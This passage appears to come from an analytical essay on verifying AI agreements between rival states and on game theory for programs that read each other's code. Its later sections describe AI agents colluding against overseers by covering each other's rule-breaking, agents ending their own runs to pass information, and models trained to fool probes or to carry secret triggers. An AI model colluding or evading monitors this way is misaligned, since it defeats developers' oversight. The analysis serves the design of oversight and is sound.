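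Secret tests also let the verifier spy on the prover. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test for whether a model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in the prover's military. The prover will therefore want to see the test first, but it could then train the model to pass. Their report suggests giving neutral states more access, developing public tools that check secret tests, and comparing tests from several countries, but it doesn't claim to have solved the problem. A feature dictionary would make the problem worse, because the verifier could use it to answer thousands of such questions at once.

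Harack and colleagues also recommend running independent mechanisms in parallel. A probe and a device that monitors network traffic suit this better than two probes, since the same training trick could deceive both probes.

### What arms control can and cannot teach

The record of nuclear verification suggests that better instruments may not be enough. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven, and that neither number followed from the science. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle the question, but they could also spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

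Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. Drawing on arms control, he warns that the evidence an inspector needs often comes with secrets she shouldn't have. Missile silos are fairly easy to recognise from a distance, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons inside a factory full of unrelated trade secrets. A computing cluster lies somewhere in between, because it is large and uses a lot of power but may serve commercial customers and the military at once.

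Better analysis can also increase the danger of spying. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and learn more from them later with better tools. Politicians also decide how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of the test ban could argue that a huge underground cavity might muffle an explosion, and assume it would work as well as possible. These difficulties reinforce one another, since fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt and leads the other side to demand more access.

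Daley would slow this cycle by requiring what he calls filterability. A monitoring channel should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what information leaves. Daley is writing about computation. Raw activations would meet this requirement much less easily, because activation oracles can sometimes recover the surrounding text from them. Releasing only a probe's score would leak less, but it would leave the verifier almost no way to test whether the probe was faithful.

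Daley applies the comparison only to methods of verification, not to strategy. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. But the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, and in that case the leader would have no reason to warn its rival. In the game above, suppose that defecting against a cooperator earns 20 instead of 5, and that the deceived side loses 20 instead of getting 0. Readings would then have to be right about 92 per cent of the time before reciprocating became the better choice.

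The things to be verified also change faster in AI than in nuclear arms control. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for verifying what became the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A limit on training computation may become outdated as developers learn to train capable models with less, and a probe may need retraining for every new model.

### American and Chinese positions

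American and Chinese researchers already work together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under a government ministry. Cooperation between the two governments has been far more limited. They held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

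On the American side, companies have become more interested in verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo builds such tools, so it has an interest in the outcome. It lists some claims that a scheme might check:

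- A set of chips runs finished models and does not train new ones.
- The model in use is one that has passed certain tests.
- A training run follows agreed code and data.

Interpretability could contribute to the tests in the second claim, but none of the three claims is about a model's internal reasoning. The work is at the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system that checks computations by repeating them. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures.

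After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel is a modest start because each side can decide what to report without letting the other inspect anything.

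### Programs that read each other

AI agents may have to decide within seconds whether to trust one another. One possible advantage they have over states is that an agent is a program, which another program can in principle read in full. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed analysing this situation as a game in which each designer submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program reads the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer could do better by submitting a different program.

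Tennenholtz showed that cooperation can be such an equilibrium. Suppose both designers submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, both get 3. If one designer switches to any other program, the other's program defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 1. The weakness is that two equally cooperative programs of this kind will defect against each other if their code differs by a single character.

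*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs about each other's behaviour instead of comparing text. One of them, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches every proof of up to $k$ characters and cooperates only if one proves that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system is sound, no other program can exploit DUPOC.

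When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, each program seems to wait for the other. Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and academics, and around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. In fact, both cooperate if $k$ is large enough. Let $p$ be the statement that they cooperate, and let $\Box_k p$ mean that $p$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters. The programs' code guarantees that $\Box_k p \to p$, because they will find any such proof and act on it. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, then makes $p$ itself provable. The argument runs roughly as follows:

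1. Logicians can construct a sentence Ψ that means "if the programs can verify this sentence, they will cooperate".
2. If the programs could verify Ψ, they could also verify that they will cooperate.
3. Programs that verify this do cooperate. So if they can verify Ψ, they cooperate, which is exactly what Ψ asserts, and Ψ is therefore true.
4. This reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ. The programs can find it, so they cooperate.

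DUPOC also gives designers a reason to write legible programs, because it defects against even a cooperative program if the code is too tangled to analyse. Searching every possible proof would take far too long in practice, but Critch and colleagues note that the programs could finish almost at once if they checked the known proof first.

CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. By the same logic, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier. Critch and colleagues warn that if two rival human institutions cooperate only because they understand each other too poorly to predict betrayal, opening their internal workings could start a self-fulfilling expectation of defection. They advise institutions that are about to become more transparent to adopt DUPOC-like policies first. For rival AI developers,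 this would mean agreeing, before they exchange readings, what each will do when a reading shows that the other is keeping its promise.

### When programs see only part of each other

Real agents rarely have each other's complete code, and even complete weights would not tell them what a large model will do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, extend the theory to partial information. A program in their model receives a belief, which is a list of programs that its opponent might be, with a probability for each. A belief map determines which belief the opponent's actual program produces:

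$$\tau : \Sigma \to \Delta(\Sigma),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of available programs and $\Delta(\Sigma)$ is the set of probability distributions over them. If every program produces a belief that names it with certainty, the map is fully transparent. If all programs produce the same belief, it reveals nothing.

The receiving program adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with if it were sure who they were. It cooperates if the total reaches a threshold $\alpha$, which Duclaux and colleagues call its caution. For example, the program might assign a probability of 70 per cent to DUPOC and 30 per cent to a program that always defects. If it would cooperate with DUPOC but not with the defector, the total is 0.7, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8.

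Duclaux and colleagues prove that some kinds of transparency are useless. Suppose each player can replace any program it submits with one that leaves the opponent with the same belief but takes any action the player likes. Then the only stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program are those of the original game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. This is because a cooperating player could switch to a program that looks the same but defects, and the opponent would not notice and would keep cooperating.

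Their experiments use eight small programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect. Each program scores 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 3 and the program it defects against scores −1. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that score above average become more common. With full transparency, every population that started from a random mixture ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. A set of ten programs gave the same result in 97.5 per cent of populations.

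To model partial transparency, they built one family of belief maps from how similarly the programs behave and another from how similar their source code is. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a map removes. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for maps based on behaviour and 0.07 for maps based on code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

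Such sharp thresholds may depend on the particular programs. Some results also depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the alternative answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no single threshold separated cooperation from defection. These transparency levels measure something different from $q$ in the game above, so 0.48 and 0.63 can't be compared.

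### Cooperation against the overseer

Cooperation between agents can be bad for people. Many proposals for controlling AI depend on one agent checking or arguing against another. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between such agents as mutual cooperation, and warn that greater transparency between agents could make collusion easier to sustain. The Hugging Face attack, in which some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, partly motivated their work.

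The game with imperfect readings covers this case with the same payoffs. Two agents review each other's work, and both have broken a rule. An agent that reports its partner gets 5 if the partner stays silent, and the silent partner gets nothing. If both stay silent they get 3 each, and if both report they get 1 each. The developer wants both to report, so it now needs the agents' accuracy in reading each other to stay below the threshold of about 63 per cent. Above that, a policy of protecting anyone who would protect them in return gives the agents a higher payoff than always reporting. If they recognise willing partners 90 per cent of the time, the developer has to keep their chance of detecting an informer below about 53 per cent.

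A developer can influence these rates, and Duclaux and colleagues treat the belief map as a design choice. She could hide which agent produced a piece of work, remove private messages from what the reviewer sees, or use a different model as the reviewer. The last measure may matter most, because copies of one model might predict each other well without reading code or activations. She should also send probe results to human overseers but not to the agents. If she gives a rival's inspectors access to her models' internals, she needs to make sure the models don't get the same access to each other.

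### Readings of a party that wants to be misread

Neither DUPOC nor the reciprocator is yet a practical design for large neural networks. DUPOC needs a proof of what its opponent will do, and nobody can supply one for a frontier language model. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their small programs and such models, and expect interpretability to help agents reason about each other's behaviour. A reciprocator needs only a reading that is right often enough, but nobody knows $q$ for any interpretability tool used on a party that wants to be misread.

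Researchers usually measure a tool's accuracy on models that nobody has trained to deceive that tool. Even modest disguise can lower that accuracy. The Gemini probe, for example, missed far more attacks once another model had disguised them. A rival could use much stronger methods, such as training its model against a copy of the agreed probe until the readings looked honest, or building a model that behaves well until it sees a secret trigger. The rate $d$ therefore depends on the rival's skill and effort as well as on the tool.

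The theorem about look-alikes suggests a better test than average accuracy. Researchers could have a team train models to break the agreement while producing the same readings as models that keep it, then count how many the tool still catches. If the tool recognised honest models 90 per cent of the time and the team got the detection rate for dishonest ones down to 40 per cent, defecting would earn 3.4 and reciprocating 2.89, so the readings could not support the agreement. If the tool still caught 80 per cent, the result would be encouraging but not decisive, because a state with more money and time might find a disguise that the team had missed.
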